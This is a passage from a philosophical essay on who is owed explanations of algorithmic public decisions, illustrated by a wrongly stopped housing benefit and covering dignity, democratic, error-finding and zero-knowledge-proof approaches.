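It also matters whom the expert works for. A caseworker can open the file but works for the agency that stopped the payment, while a law-centre adviser works for the claimant but has to ask the council for the file. Vredenburgh says caseworkers sometimes act as advocates, and compares them with union representatives, who explain managers' reasons to workers and bargain on the workers' behalf. A claimant who disagrees with the council would be better off with someone like the union representative, provided that person can see her file.

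### What an adviser can do for her

Contesting a mistake is the easiest of the three abilities to delegate. The adviser can write the appeal, and the claimant can get her rent money back without understanding the regulation it cites. She still has to decide whether to appeal, and may have to supply some of the facts.

The claimant can delegate some of the work of representing her interests to the adviser. If the council proposes a new rule about lodgers, the adviser can probably write a better response than she can. But people are often the best judges of their own interests, which is one of Vredenburgh's reasons for wanting them to have a say. Some claimants would accept stricter checks in return for faster payments, and others would not. The adviser won't know which the claimant prefers without asking her, and she can't give a useful answer until someone has told her what the rule would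 do.

Planning her life around the rules seems much harder for the claimant to delegate. A housing adviser can give her useful instructions without explaining them, such as to phone before anyone moves in, just as an accountant can tell a client to pay £3,000 into a pension before April. But such instructions cover only the choices that the adviser has thought of. The claimant may be wondering whether her sister can stay for the summer, whether to take a job with irregular hours, or whether to get married. The effect on her rent is only one of the things she cares about, and the adviser may know nothing about the others. The adviser can work out how each choice would affect her rent, but the claimant has to hear the answer and decide whether the choice is worth it.

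Buijsman reads Vredenburgh as caring about people's ability to do these things themselves, even if the outcomes would be the same without it. A person can still delegate an appeal on this view, because people can have an ability that they exercise only with help. Someone who can't drive can still get to work if there's a bus, and the claimant can contest a decision if she can ask an adviser to do it and can tell the adviser to stop. If the adviser picked her case, argued it and settled it without consulting her, she might get her money back, but she wouldn't have advocated for herself.

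### When the expert knows more than the client

Vredenburgh intends experts to support the people they help. An expert who finds a troubling pattern can explain it to the people it affects, along with the rules that the decision-maker seems to have broken. But an expert can easily substitute for a client in some respects while supporting her in others.

An adviser who has agreed to keep a council's fraud indicators secret may be able to use them to win a claimant's appeal, but may not be free to give her practical advice. If the adviser tells her to stop former lodgers from using her address for their post, she can guess that this is one of the indicators. To keep the indicators secret, the council would have to restrict what the adviser can tell her to do, as well as who sees the documents.

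Other kinds of secrecy are harmless. An adviser who finds a pattern in forty claimants' files shouldn't show one claimant the other thirty-nine. She only needs to know that the register is often out of date, which the adviser can tell her without naming anyone.

A client may also fail to understand an explanation even when nobody withholds it. The adviser might go through the council's letter with her three times and still not get the point across. If the council owed her understanding, it would have failed, though it's hard to see what more it could have done. Vredenburgh writes of people having the opportunity to understand how to conform to the rules, which suggests that the council owes her a fair chance to understand, including decent help. The adviser can then take over the appeal and still tell her whatever she can use, such as that she should keep proof of the date a lodger leaves.

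The claimant can refuse the help, and she can surely decline the council's explanation of its decision. But on this view an institution that people can't avoid is fair and legitimate only if they can advocate for themselves within it. So even if she refuses both, the council must still have rules that it can explain and keep experts available to her neighbours.

### Decisions that have no checklist

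Cordasco and Véliz (2026) object that the interest in self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to explanation. To be useful for self-advocacy, an explanation has to be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that it can be independently checked. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the criteria and can't set them in advance. This conflict arises when people make the decisions, and a similar one arises with AI systems. Requiring what they call thick explanations would therefore make these decisions systematically worse.

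A theatre panel hiring an artistic director may work out what it wants only after meeting the candidates, and it may be right to prefer one for reasons that nobody on the panel can state precisely. If rejected candidates could demand reasons and check them, the panel might rely instead on things it can document, such as the number of plays each candidate has directed, and choose a worse director.

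The objection gives the council much less of an excuse, because regulations already set out who qualifies for housing benefit. *No right to an explanation* is a greater threat to the claimant's case, because it argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one, even for a specific bureaucratic decision.

Giving the explanation to an expert would solve only part of the problem that Cordasco and Véliz raise. An expert can follow a more complicated explanation than a candidate can, and might be able to check it against a few hundred other decisions. But if the panel has no reliable account of its reasons, it has nothing to give the expert either. If it changes how it chooses directors so that it can give one, its choices get worse no matter who reads the explanation.

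Cordasco and Véliz think decision-makers sometimes owe people thick explanations anyway, for reasons of legality, fairness or trust. These reasons could favour different recipients. A judge can use an explanation to decide whether a decision was lawful, while someone who sees every application is better placed to notice unfairness than a candidate who sees only her own.

Explanations may also reduce accuracy less than the objection suggests. Buijsman cites several studies that failed to find a clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy in AI systems. More accurate systems also don't always lead to more accurate decisions. Buijsman describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse and put in less effort than those with a 75% accurate one. This is a good reason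 not to judge a hiring process by the accuracy of its software alone, but it doesn't show that a theatre panel could state its reasons without choosing worse directors.

### Software as the free expert

Providing free experts would be expensive, and Vredenburgh suggests that some of them could be AI systems that generate explanations in response to people's questions. Vredenburgh has in mind decisions that hand out opportunities, such as jobs, where a single rejection usually matters less. Human experts would then have more time for people who are appealing. Vredenburgh sees a stronger case for human experts when a decision can harm people, giving the examples of legal aid in criminal cases and caseworkers in welfare systems. The housing claimant should therefore probably have a human expert to talk to.

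Still, an AI system might be particularly good at helping her plan. She could ask about her sister at midnight and about a new job the next morning, and get the answers directly. For an appeal, it matters more who runs the system. If the council runs it, the system may have access to her file, but she has the same reason to be wary of it as of a caseworker. If the law centre runs it, it could also look for patterns across cases, if claimants agree to share their questions.

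Vredenburgh also considers the worry that a simplified account of a complicated system can give people an illusion of understanding. An AI system could create this illusion by fluently describing sensible rules that the council doesn't follow. The claimant might then turn away a lodger she could have kept, or take one and lose the benefit.

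## The view that explanations are owed mainly to the political community

Lazar thinks the council owes explanations to the people its decisions constrain, but primarily to the political community that authorises it to act. A claimant with a clear letter and a good adviser may know why the council stopped her rent money, but her neighbours may still not know whether the council could lawfully use the register this way, or whether an elected councillor or a software contractor set the cut-off of 80.

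Lazar circulated the argument in 2022 and later revised it for *Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* under a new title, *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. The revised version applies only to high-stakes governing power. Stopping someone's housing benefit is clearly an exercise of such power, but a shop's rejection of one applicant for a Saturday job probably isn't.

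### From power to explanation

Lazar defines power as one-way control, where you can shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes and they can't do the same to you. Governing means deciding, applying and enforcing an institution's norms. Councils do this, and so do social media companies when they decide what people may post.

Even when someone uses power well, for example to protect the weak from the strong, it is in tension with individual freedom, people's standing as equals and a community's control over its own affairs. People have good reason to overthrow a wise and kind dictator just because he is a dictator. So besides making the right decisions, the council needs procedural legitimacy, which depends on how it decides, and proper authority, which depends on who decides. Procedural legitimacy requires clear public rules, appropriate evidence and similar treatment of similar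 cases. It also requires that the council doesn't reach the right answer by luck.

Crucially, people must be able to tell whether the council meets these conditions. Lazar argues that if you can't tell whether others are treating you as an equal, they aren't. Authority depends on authorisation, which works rather like consent. If you lend a friend your car while you're abroad and tell nobody else, your neighbour has good reason to stop the friend from driving off. The friend needs your keys, or some other sign that you agreed. You can also withdraw your consent to a loan, but a community can't withdraw an authorisation it doesn't know it has given.

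Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint special litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. If the constable had real authority, the order would give you some reason to obey and passers-by some reason not to interfere. But the constable can't prove the appointment, and you have no way to check it. Lazar concludes that the town has tried and failed to give the constables authority.

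To check whether the council is using its power properly, people need to understand how it made its decisions and who made them, so the council must be able to explain both. It owes this explanation to everyone to whom it owes legitimacy and authority. That includes the claimant, whose freedom it has constrained, but Lazar puts the wider community first because its members' equality is at stake and their authorisation licenses the council's power. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) goes too far when it says the duty is not about affected people understanding their own outcomes, because the council owes them an explanation too.

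The example of the constables shows that authority needs to be public, but it doesn't obviously show that the community comes first. The person who most needs to check the constable's authority is the one holding the litter, and that person would be no better off if the town gave its list of names only to a committee that met in private. Either a public register or a badge that people had good reason to trust would solve the problem.

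### What the council would have to provide

This view requires less of the council's letters than the views based on dignity or self-advocacy do, but more of its records. The council must enable any reasonably competent citizen to work out whether it is using its power properly, but it doesn't have to tailor an explanation to each resident. Lazar thinks it is fair to expect some effort from citizens. A council might therefore meet this requirement without giving a claimant who struggles with official English anything she can use.

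The council doesn't have to explain every decision, but it must be able to if someone asks, or at least have the materials from which others could construct an explanation. It can often explain the system instead of the individual decision, depending on the stakes and how feasible a detailed explanation is.

For the housing system, the council would have to state the rule for stopping payments and the data behind the score. It would have to show whether a trivial change to a claim, such as correcting a misspelt street name, could move the score from 79 to 81. If its engineers had several equally accurate models that would each have stopped different people's payments, residents should know how the engineers chose between them. Residents should also be able to trace the authority of whoever set the cut-off back to the voters. The revised version of Lazar's argument adds that none of this requires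 explaining the inner workings of an inscrutable model.

Explanations like these can expose failures that affect thousands of people. A class action over Robodebt, the Australian government's system for estimating welfare debts, revealed that the system used a rule of averaging people's incomes, which Lazar says it should not have applied.

### Secrets and representatives

Explaining how a fraud-detection system works could help people evade it. Lazar accepts that secrecy sometimes outweighs the demand for an explanation, but replies that this worry counts mainly against explaining decisions to affected people, because they would change their behaviour. If the council owes the community an explanation, it can give one to the community's representatives.

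Lazar gives the example of a military that uses AI against its country's adversaries. Nobody expects the military to explain its decisions to the adversaries, since this would defeat the purpose. But the military acts in its own citizens' name and with their resources, so the demand for an explanation is just as strong, and the military should explain its decisions to the citizens' democratic representatives in a secure setting.

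The example shows that a community can have a claim to an explanation that the people affected by a decision lack. It applies much less well to the claimant, who belongs to the community in whose name the council acts and is not its adversary. The council has stopped her payment on a suspicion she could disprove with a letter. Even in war, a family whose house the military destroyed by mistake would seem to have a better claim to know why than the average taxpayer.

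De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, also favours restricting full disclosure to oversight bodies, but for practical reasons. Besides helping people to game the system, publishing everything could leak personal data and weaken companies' competitive edge, and the public would learn little from algorithms that are hard to interpret. De Laat notes that gaming isn't always harmful. A hotel that learns guests rate it on cleanliness can improve its rating only by cleaning its rooms more thoroughly. Gaming becomes a problem when a system relies on indicators that merely predict the quality it is meant to assess.

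This distinction limits how much the council can reasonably hide. Using an address for post may be only an indicator of fraud, and people could avoid doing it without becoming more honest. But who lives with the claimant, and what they earn, matters under the benefit rules, so the council protects nothing by hiding from her that it thinks a second adult lives with her.

### Democratic reasons for telling individuals

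Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, draws on the democratic ideal that power must be justifiable to everyone subject to it, but directs the justification to affected people rather than primarily to the political community. When a bank's credit-scoring system refuses a loan, the customer can demand a justification, and the bank must explain how the system works and why it is appropriate. If the customer rejects the justification, the bank may have to reconsider the decision or face a sanction.

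The difficulty is deciding whose standards should settle the dispute. If the bank's standards apply, its justification becomes a formality, but if the customer's apply, anyone with unusual views can veto even the most accurate and ethical system. Binns turns to public reason, the idea that rules should rest on principles all reasonable people could accept rather than on controversial doctrines. Both the bank in defending its system and the customer in objecting to it must appeal to such principles. For example, someone who used to get preferential access to housing because of their religion would have no valid complaint if they lost it under a fairer scoring system.

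So for Binns, the whole community's standards apply, but the customer receives the justification. Lazar objects that justification alone does not make a decision legitimate, because the wrong person can make a justifiable decision in the wrong way. That is a good reason to require more information, but not to give it to anyone other than the affected person. The council could explain to the claimant how it decided, who set the rule and why the rule is defensible.

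In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) come closer to Lazar's view, taking the perspective of society or of a regulator acting for it. Design publicity means telling the public what a system is for, how its designers turned that goal into something measurable, how well it performs, and whether the organisation applies it consistently. In their example, a stadium uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The vendor would have to disclose, among other things, that it treats letting in a terrorist as no worse than wrongly turning away a fan. Security experts could then object that letting in a terrorist is much worse.

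A fan who learns only that the camera matched his face to a photograph can't raise that objection. Loi and colleagues point out that explaining a decision by the features behind it presupposes that the organisation may judge people by those features. Such explanations also can't reveal patterns that appear only over many decisions, such as a higher error rate for one group.

Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* gives affected people a further reason to want public explanations. Some systems could tell a person only what to change to get a different result. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, which might be something such as turning up on time for appointments, moving house or getting mental health treatment. The parents would have little choice but to obey, without knowing whether the advice made sense. The explanation would help them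 but also give the state more power over them. Pamuk would instead have governments justify whole systems to the public, by standards the public has settled politically.

This is a strong objection to giving people instructions in place of reasons, but a weaker one to telling them the reasons. Parents at risk of losing a child would surely want to know what the authorities thought they had done, even if the public had already approved the system.

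### The claimant's own complaint

Lazar considers someone who gets the right decision from a body that made it illegitimately or without authority. They may have been wronged, perhaps because the body ignored their due process rights, but often they have no valid complaint because the decision was correct. The rest of the community clearly does, because it has the right to determine who exercises power and how. This seems plausible when, for example, an unauthorised contractor correctly stops payments to a man who has hidden his partner's income.

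The claimant's position is different because the council got her case wrong. Lazar can say that she has a complaint about the money. He can also say that she has a complaint about the explanation, both as a citizen and as someone whose freedom the council has constrained. But if the council explains its system fully to the city's elected representatives, and they reasonably conclude that the system is legitimate, the council seems to have met the publicity requirement. She still doesn't know that the register lists her lodger. She lacks an explanation of her own case, which goes beyond the explanation of the system that she shares with everyone else.

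Loi and colleagues might deny that she has even the first complaint. They argue that if a system has a justified design and the organisation applies it consistently, all its decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. They adapt this from John Rawls's idea that the results of just institutions are themselves just. A bank may therefore be justified in refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it. If the customer asks for an exception, the bank can reply that it would have to make the same exception for everyone, and the system would then stop working.

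Their argument doesn't apply to the claimant. They excuse wrong predictions because the information needed to avoid them may not exist, may cost too much or may be wrong to collect. Nobody can know today whether a borrower will repay in three years, but the lodger moved out in March, and his new landlord can confirm it. The claimant wants the council to apply its usual rule to the correct facts, not to make an exception for her.

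Lazar can accept all of this by adding an individual right to an explanation, and describes Vredenburgh's argument for one as complementary. The council would then have two duties, and satisfying the representatives would fulfil only one. The community's priority would matter mainly when secrecy forces a choice between recipients.

Owing explanations mainly to the political community would also affect who can waive them, since the claimant's neighbours would have a claim of their own. The neighbours could perhaps vote to keep the fraud indicators secret. But if Lazar is right about authorisation, they couldn't vote to give up every means of telling whether the council has authority, because they would no longer know what they were authorising. They also don't seem able to waive a claim that belongs to the claimant.

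### People with no vote, or too few

In March 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy under which the State Department uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. Pamuk cites reports of 1,400 revoked visas in the first month and a half. The government showed the students no evidence. It first referred them to a 1952 immigration law and later mentioned only a criminal-records check.

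Pamuk rightly stresses that the public couldn't understand or question the policy, but the students seem to have the more serious complaint. Lazar's account gives them a claim to an explanation, because the policy constrains their freedom and, as residents, they arguably belong to the community that the US government governs. Someone applying for a visa from abroad has a weaker claim on either ground. On this view, if officials explained the tool to Congress in a closed session and Congress was satisfied, they would have met the main part of their obligation, even though none of the students would know what they had supposedly posted. It is hard to believe that the officials would owe a voter in Ohio an explanation before they owed the students one.

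Citizens can be in a similar position if they belong to a small or unpopular group. A councillor whose voters mostly own their homes has little to gain from asking awkward questions about housing benefit, and may be glad to hear that 94% of the stops were correct. The councillor may also depend on technical advisers. Pamuk warns that publishing the details of AI systems tends to empower private-sector experts, who answer to nobody and can clarify or obscure those details. That danger is probably greater in a closed meeting, where no outside expert can contradict them.

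Even a well-meaning representative may fail to see an injustice. Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, describes a talented working-class student of colour at a prejudiced elite college. His tutors criticise him more and help him less than other students, and his classmates insult him. The dean, who isn't openly prejudiced, sees only tough love and banter. The student drops out, and perhaps even he concludes that he lacked the talent. Explaining the college's practices to the dean in confidence might have made no difference.

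Lazar's own argument from equality gives minorities some protection here. If people must be able to tell that others are treating them as equals, a minority should not have to take the majority's word for it. On this argument, the council should give tenants' groups its error rates for different groups of claimants, even if only councillors may see the fraud indicators, because nobody could use the error rates to cheat.

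### Legitimacy that nobody can see

Brinkmann uses the college case in a more basic challenge to the idea that legitimacy must be visible, meaning that anyone with average mental capacities could feasibly find out whether a government is legitimate. Extreme injustice makes a government illegitimate, but ordinary people sometimes can't recognise such injustice, so they sometimes can't tell that their government is illegitimate. Many members of past societies built on slavery or colonial exploitation, for example, were in no position to see what was wrong with those societies. Brinkmann adds that we use the idea of legitimacy to criticise the existing order, which partly determines what people can find out. If a government could be illegitimate only when people were able to find that out, criticism would fail where people most need it.

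Lazar can accept both arguments. Under the publicity requirement, a government is legitimate only if people can establish its legitimacy. This doesn't imply that people can always detect an illegitimate government. A society that hides its injustice from everybody is illegitimate on Lazar's view too.

The most serious objection to this view is that a government could be legitimate even if people can't tell that it is. Brinkmann thinks a radical feminist government dismantling patriarchy could have the right to make laws and demand obedience, even if some sexist citizens couldn't know it had this right. Lazar could answer that these citizens can still check whether the government won the election, followed its published rules and used proper evidence. They may think its aims are terrible, but whether those aims are good is a separate question from whether the government has procedural legitimacy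 and authority.

This reply works well for elections and published rules, but less well for discrimination. Treating similar cases alike is part of procedural legitimacy, and the dean is a reasonably competent person who can't see that the college fails to do it. Brinkmann argues that limiting the audience to reasonable people begs the question if "reasonable" means having the right values, and otherwise still includes people like the dean. Lazar's standard concerns competence, not values, so it includes the dean. A college that did treat everyone alike might be equally unable to prove it to students with good reason to be suspicious.

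I also doubt that authority vanishes whenever people can't verify it. Suppose the town appoints its litter constables at a public meeting, and years later, when everyone has forgotten the names, a fire destroys the only list. They still seem to be constables, even though they can't prove it. Lazar treats legitimacy and authority as matters of degree, so one could say that they have less authority than before, though that sounds odd too. If they keep all of it, an explanation is evidence of authority and not part of what creates it. You would still have good reason to ignore a stranger who claimed to be a constable, and the town would still owe its residents a new list. Likewise, the council would still have to let residents check its power, but failing to do so wouldn't by itself make its decisions illegitimate.

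## The view that explanations should go to whoever can best find errors

On another view, explanations matter because they expose mistakes, bias and unlawful decisions, so decision-makers should give them to whoever is best at finding such faults. Letting people check the council's decisions does little good if none of them notices what is wrong. Similarly, a health inspector reads a restaurant's log of fridge temperatures, even though diners have the most to lose from spoiled food, because few diners would know what to look for.

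On this view, the council owes the claimant a correct decision, and an explanation is only one means of reaching it. If an auditor would find more mistakes than she would, she has no complaint when the explanation goes to the auditor instead. She also cannot release the council from explaining itself, because the fault that stopped her payment may be stopping other people's.

### Too busy to audit a computer

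Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm*, argue that individual rights to an explanation could create a "transparency fallacy". They compare these rights to online consent. The law treats people who tick a box under a privacy policy as controlling their own data, but there is little evidence that most of them read the policy, and they cannot negotiate it. Similarly, most people have too little time, money and expertise to use an explanation of a machine-learning system, which derives its rule from past data. Explanations may be even worse than consent, since even the most capable person might get one that means too little to act on. *Enslaving the Algorithm* calls the result an illusion of a remedy.

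People's lack of time and expertise is as much a reason to help them as to bypass them, and Vredenburgh's free experts would provide some of that help. A right that hardly anyone uses can still expose faults. If the council wrongly stops 600 payments because the register still lists lodgers who have moved out, and only one claimant in fifty complains, the council will get twelve letters about the same error.

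Edwards and Veale's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that data protection law gives rights to individuals, but the harm often comes from how a system classifies groups. You can explore your own case, for example by using a website that shows what might change your credit score. Finding out how the system would treat someone else is much harder, because you would have to invent a convincing person. British intelligence services have the same difficulty, since a spy's false identity may now need a long history of matching phone locations. Edwards and Veale would rather let regulators and charities review whole systems than limit them to challenging decisions on behalf of individuals.

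### Five hundred reasonable letters

Suppose the council uses another system to decide who gets a hardship grant. Of the 2,000 applicants, 1,000 were born in the country and 1,000 abroad. The system refuses 20% of those born in the country and 30% of those born abroad. All 500 refused applicants get a letter saying that their income records were incomplete, which is true in every case.

An applicant born abroad could read her letter carefully and find nothing wrong with it, because the rule sounds sensible and the council has applied it to accurate information. If she compares letters with a refused applicant who was born in the country, she will find the same explanation in both.

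A law centre might not notice the problem either. If 50 refused applicants ask for help, and they are typical of the 500, about 30 will have been born abroad. But the adviser can't tell whether the council refuses people born abroad more often or more of them applied. To calculate a refusal rate, the adviser would also need to count successful applicants, who have no reason to visit a law centre.

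An auditor with the council's records could find the gap in minutes. If both groups had the same chance of refusal, a gap this large would arise by luck less than once in a million times. However, the gap doesn't show that the system makes more mistakes about one group. The auditor also needs to know who qualified for a grant. Suppose the council refused everyone who didn't qualify, along with some people who did:

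| | Refused | Didn't qualify | Wrongly refused | Share of qualified applicants wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the country | 200 | 150 | 50 of 850 | 6% |
| Born abroad, if 150 didn't qualify | 300 | 150 | 150 of 850 | 18% |
| Born abroad, if 250 didn't qualify | 300 | 250 | 50 of 750 | 7% |

The system refuses 20% of one group and 30% of the other, whether 150 or 250 of the applicants born abroad didn't qualify. If 150 didn't qualify, it wrongly refuses qualified people born abroad three times as often as qualified people in the other group. If 250 didn't qualify, its error rates for the two groups are nearly the same.

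### The people who make the rules

Even if the auditor shows that the system is unfair to people born abroad, someone has to work out why. Perhaps it asks for twelve months of payslips from one employer, and people born abroad more often have several short jobs. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, argues that the debate has concentrated on explanations for affected people and neglected the people who run the system. In large organisations, different people set goals, turn them into rules, apply the rules and review the results, and they need explanations from one another. In the housing case, councillors want less fraud, a data team builds the score, officials handle claims and a tribunal hears appeals. If the data team can't explain the score, the officials won't know when to overrule it.

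Strandburg also points out that having to explain a rule can improve it before anyone reads the explanation. Writing down the reasoning exposes gaps in it, and people take more care if they expect critics to read it. So the person writing the explanation may be the one who finds the error. But this works less well if the data team belongs to a contractor whose confidentiality agreement keeps the explanation from outsiders.

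Strandburg's best example of a fault that testing missed comes from medicine. Researchers trained a model to sort pneumonia patients by risk, and it did very well in tests, but nobody could read its rule. They also trained a less accurate but readable model on the same data, and by reading it they found that it treated patients with asthma as low risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had routinely put these patients in intensive care, so they had tended to recover. The unreadable model had presumably learned the same pattern, and more testing on the same records would not have revealed it.

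This is a good argument for explaining models to doctors, though perhaps not only to doctors. A patient who heard that her asthma had lowered her risk score might well have been astonished, though she would have been poorly placed to dispute it while struggling to breathe.

Much of a machine-learning system is easy to explain even if its rule is unreadable. The council can say what the score is meant to predict, which facts go into it and how officials should use it. Strandburg would have government bodies publish this information for comment, without letting them withhold it as a trade secret, and record where the training data came from and how the system performed in tests. Members of the public might notice that the data leaves out people like them, although small advocacy groups would struggle to keep up with every system. Besides finding errors, Strandburg gives democracy and respect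 as reasons for explaining rules.

Overseers can also miss a fault because of how the organisation keeps its records. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* warns that the design of government software affects what enters the record that courts rely on. If the council's software has no field for the date a lodger left, a judge who reads only the file won't know that anything is missing.

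### Results without reasons

An overseer looking for unfair patterns might not need an explanation at all. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Elanor Taylor argues that we can at least partly explain a decision by identifying something that made a difference to it, in enough detail for our purpose. Suppose a bank tells a customer that it refused her a mortgage because she had no long-term loan history. This may help her plan, but it doesn't show whether the system is fair. Loan history might matter because it is a sign of responsible borrowing, or only because people who have one tend to be rich. To find out which, we need the reason for using loan history. Taylor doubts that it makes sense to ask a computer for its reasons, and notes that companies often keep their own reasons secret.

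Taylor would therefore look at results instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, Taylor thinks that is enough to justify doing something about it, whatever the cause. Taylor compares this with Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think.

The results reveal the gap in the hardship grants. But the refusal rates were consistent with two very different patterns of mistakes and didn't show what to change. Taylor accepts that it is unclear how well attention to results would serve fairness and autonomy. It also matters why the reasons are unavailable. A regulator could order the bank to say why it uses loan history, even if nobody can trace how the model combines that history with 300 other factors.

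### Proving that the council followed its rule

A dishonest council could announce one rule and use another, or make an exception for a councillor's cousin. Publishing the scoring program wouldn't entirely solve this, because people could still wonder whether the council had used it in their own cases. Publication might also help people evade the rule. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) raises this risk about regulators' algorithmic tools. Cryptography can let people check that the council followed its rule without showing them the rule.

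The method uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball differ in colour. Your friend holds them behind their back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them to you again. You then say whether they swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and your chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, your friend can be confident that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which is red.

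In the housing case, the procedure would go like this:

1. Before it decides any claims, the council uses its scoring rule to compute a short string of characters, called a commitment, and publishes it. The commitment works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can feasibly work out the rule from it, and the council can't feasibly find a different rule that matches it.
2. When the council decides a claim, it publishes a commitment to the facts it used and another to the result.
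3. It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed facts, gives the committed result.
4. The claimant, or anyone else, uses a program to check the proof. They can also check that the commitment to the rule is the same in all 10,000 cases.
5. If the claimant appeals, the tribunal can order the council to reveal the rule and the facts, and can check that they match the commitments.

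A valid proof shows the claimant that the council fixed its rule in advance and applied that rule to her, whereas with a letter she would have to take the council's word for it.

The proof doesn't show that the rule is just. If the rule added 20 points for a foreign surname, every proof would still be valid. The council could also prove some facts about the rule itself, for example that changing a claimant's sex would never change her score. But the rule could still penalise part-time work, which might have much the same effect as scoring by sex.

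The proof also does not show that the facts are true. The register wrongly lists a second adult at the claimant's address, the rule turns this into a score of 86, and the proof confirms that the council did the calculation properly. If the council also kept the facts secret from her, she would have no way of spotting the mistake, even with a perfect proof.

### How large a model a proof can cover

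These proofs take much longer to make than to check. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that checking one takes between milliseconds and seconds. *zkComposer* (2026) describes a test in which a computer took less than a tenth of a second to generate a language model's response of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). Proving that the response came from the model took the same computer 147.7 seconds, more than 1,500 times as long.

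The time needed to produce these proofs has fallen quickly, however. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), an early system took 88.3 seconds to prove one result from the image classifier VGG-16, and a later one took 2.2 seconds. Xia and colleagues list a system that needs just over 13 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns from data) processed 2,048 tokens correctly. They also list a commercial system, Attestable, that proves 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. The two systems ran on different hardware, so their speeds aren't directly comparable. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied sold such proofs, and judged that proofs for the largest models still needed more research and development.

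Some proofs cover properties that an auditor would care about more. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) concerns proofs about how a model was trained. Xia and colleagues explain that such a proof can show that, on inputs an auditor chooses, the model performs as well as its developer says. The proof covers only some of the model's operations, but making the model 104 times larger increased the proving time only 8.3 times, to 130.6 seconds.

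Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, prove that a secret model treats two groups similarly. Their main measure is the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions, which in the hardship-grant example is 80% minus 70%, or 10 percentage points. They calculate a limit on this gap from the model's parameters and general population statistics, such as census figures, rather than running the model on thousands of sample cases and proving each result. Their system took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters, while earlier systems could handle only models with hundreds or thousands of parameters. An applicant could later check that the same model had decided her case.

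The guarantee may fail if the people who apply for grants differ from the population in the statistics. It also concerns favourable decisions rather than mistakes, so if 250 of the applicants born abroad didn't qualify, the council's system would do badly on this measure even though its mistakes were spread almost evenly.

The council's scoring rule is probably far smaller than a language model, so the council could perhaps produce a proof for every claim. The proofs would still depend on its records.

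### What only the claimant knows

The claimant knows that her lodger moved out in March, but the auditor has the register, the rule and the score, which are all consistent with each other. An auditor who checked all 10,000 stopped payments against the register might find no mistakes, because the mistakes are in the register. Someone would have to hear from the claimants or visit them to discover that 600 of the payments were wrongly stopped.

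An affected person can sometimes see that a decision is wrong even when the record behind it is accurate. Arkansas used to send nurses to disabled people's homes to assess how much care they needed, then replaced the visits with an algorithm. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), the system reduced an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". Someone checking that entry against his medical records might have marked it as correct. If shown the entry, the man or a visiting nurse would have seen at once that it was an absurd reason to reduce his care.

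Strandburg notes that officials who use an unreadable system can't tell whether it has overlooked something relevant. The affected person often can, but only if she knows what the system took into account. So even if explanations are only for finding errors, the council should sometimes explain its decision to her. For this purpose she needs only the facts the council relied on and where it got them, not the error rates or the history of the scoring rule. Ideally, she would get this information in time to reply before the council stops her payment.

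This treats her only as a witness. It also makes her correct the council's database for free when she is about to miss her rent. Giving people this kind of work is part of what worried Edwards and Veale.

She will probably report a mistake that costs her £600, but she has much less reason to report one that gains her the same amount. If the register leaves out people who live with claimants, an auditor will have to find the omissions by checking a sample of the payments the council approved.

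### Testing who finds what

A council could run an experiment to find out when affected people are best at finding errors. It could pick 1,000 stopped claims at random and have investigators establish the facts by visiting homes and phoning landlords. It would then randomly choose which decisions to explain to the claimants, which to advisers and which to auditors, without telling any of them what the investigators had found. The council could count how many of the known mistakes each group found, what kind they were, how many false alarms it raised and how long it took, since finding a mistake after an eviction is much less useful.

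*Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* proposes a simpler test called prospective benchmarking. An agency sets aside a random sample of cases for officials to decide by hand, then compares the system's decisions with theirs. This could reveal a badly designed scoring rule. But if the officials use the same register, they will make the same mistakes about lodgers, and their decisions will match the system's. The test would reveal those mistakes only if the officials also asked the claimants.

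Choosing who should get explanations on this view requires knowing how much the groups' findings overlap, as well as who finds the most errors. Suppose the council explains the same set of decisions to claimants and auditors, and claimants find 60 errors while auditors find 70, with only five on both lists. The auditors find more, but a council that told only them would miss 55 errors. If 58 of the 60 errors found by claimants were also on the auditors' list, telling the claimants as well would uncover only two more, and the case for telling them would have to rest mostly on something other than finding errors.

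## The view that several recipients are each owed a different explanation

On this view, the claimant, her representative and an overseer are each owed the kind of explanation they need, and explaining the decision to one would not make up for leaving out another. The council might owe explanations to both the claimant and an auditor, for different reasons, even if the auditor could find every error that claimants find.

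### Why individual rights and oversight need each other

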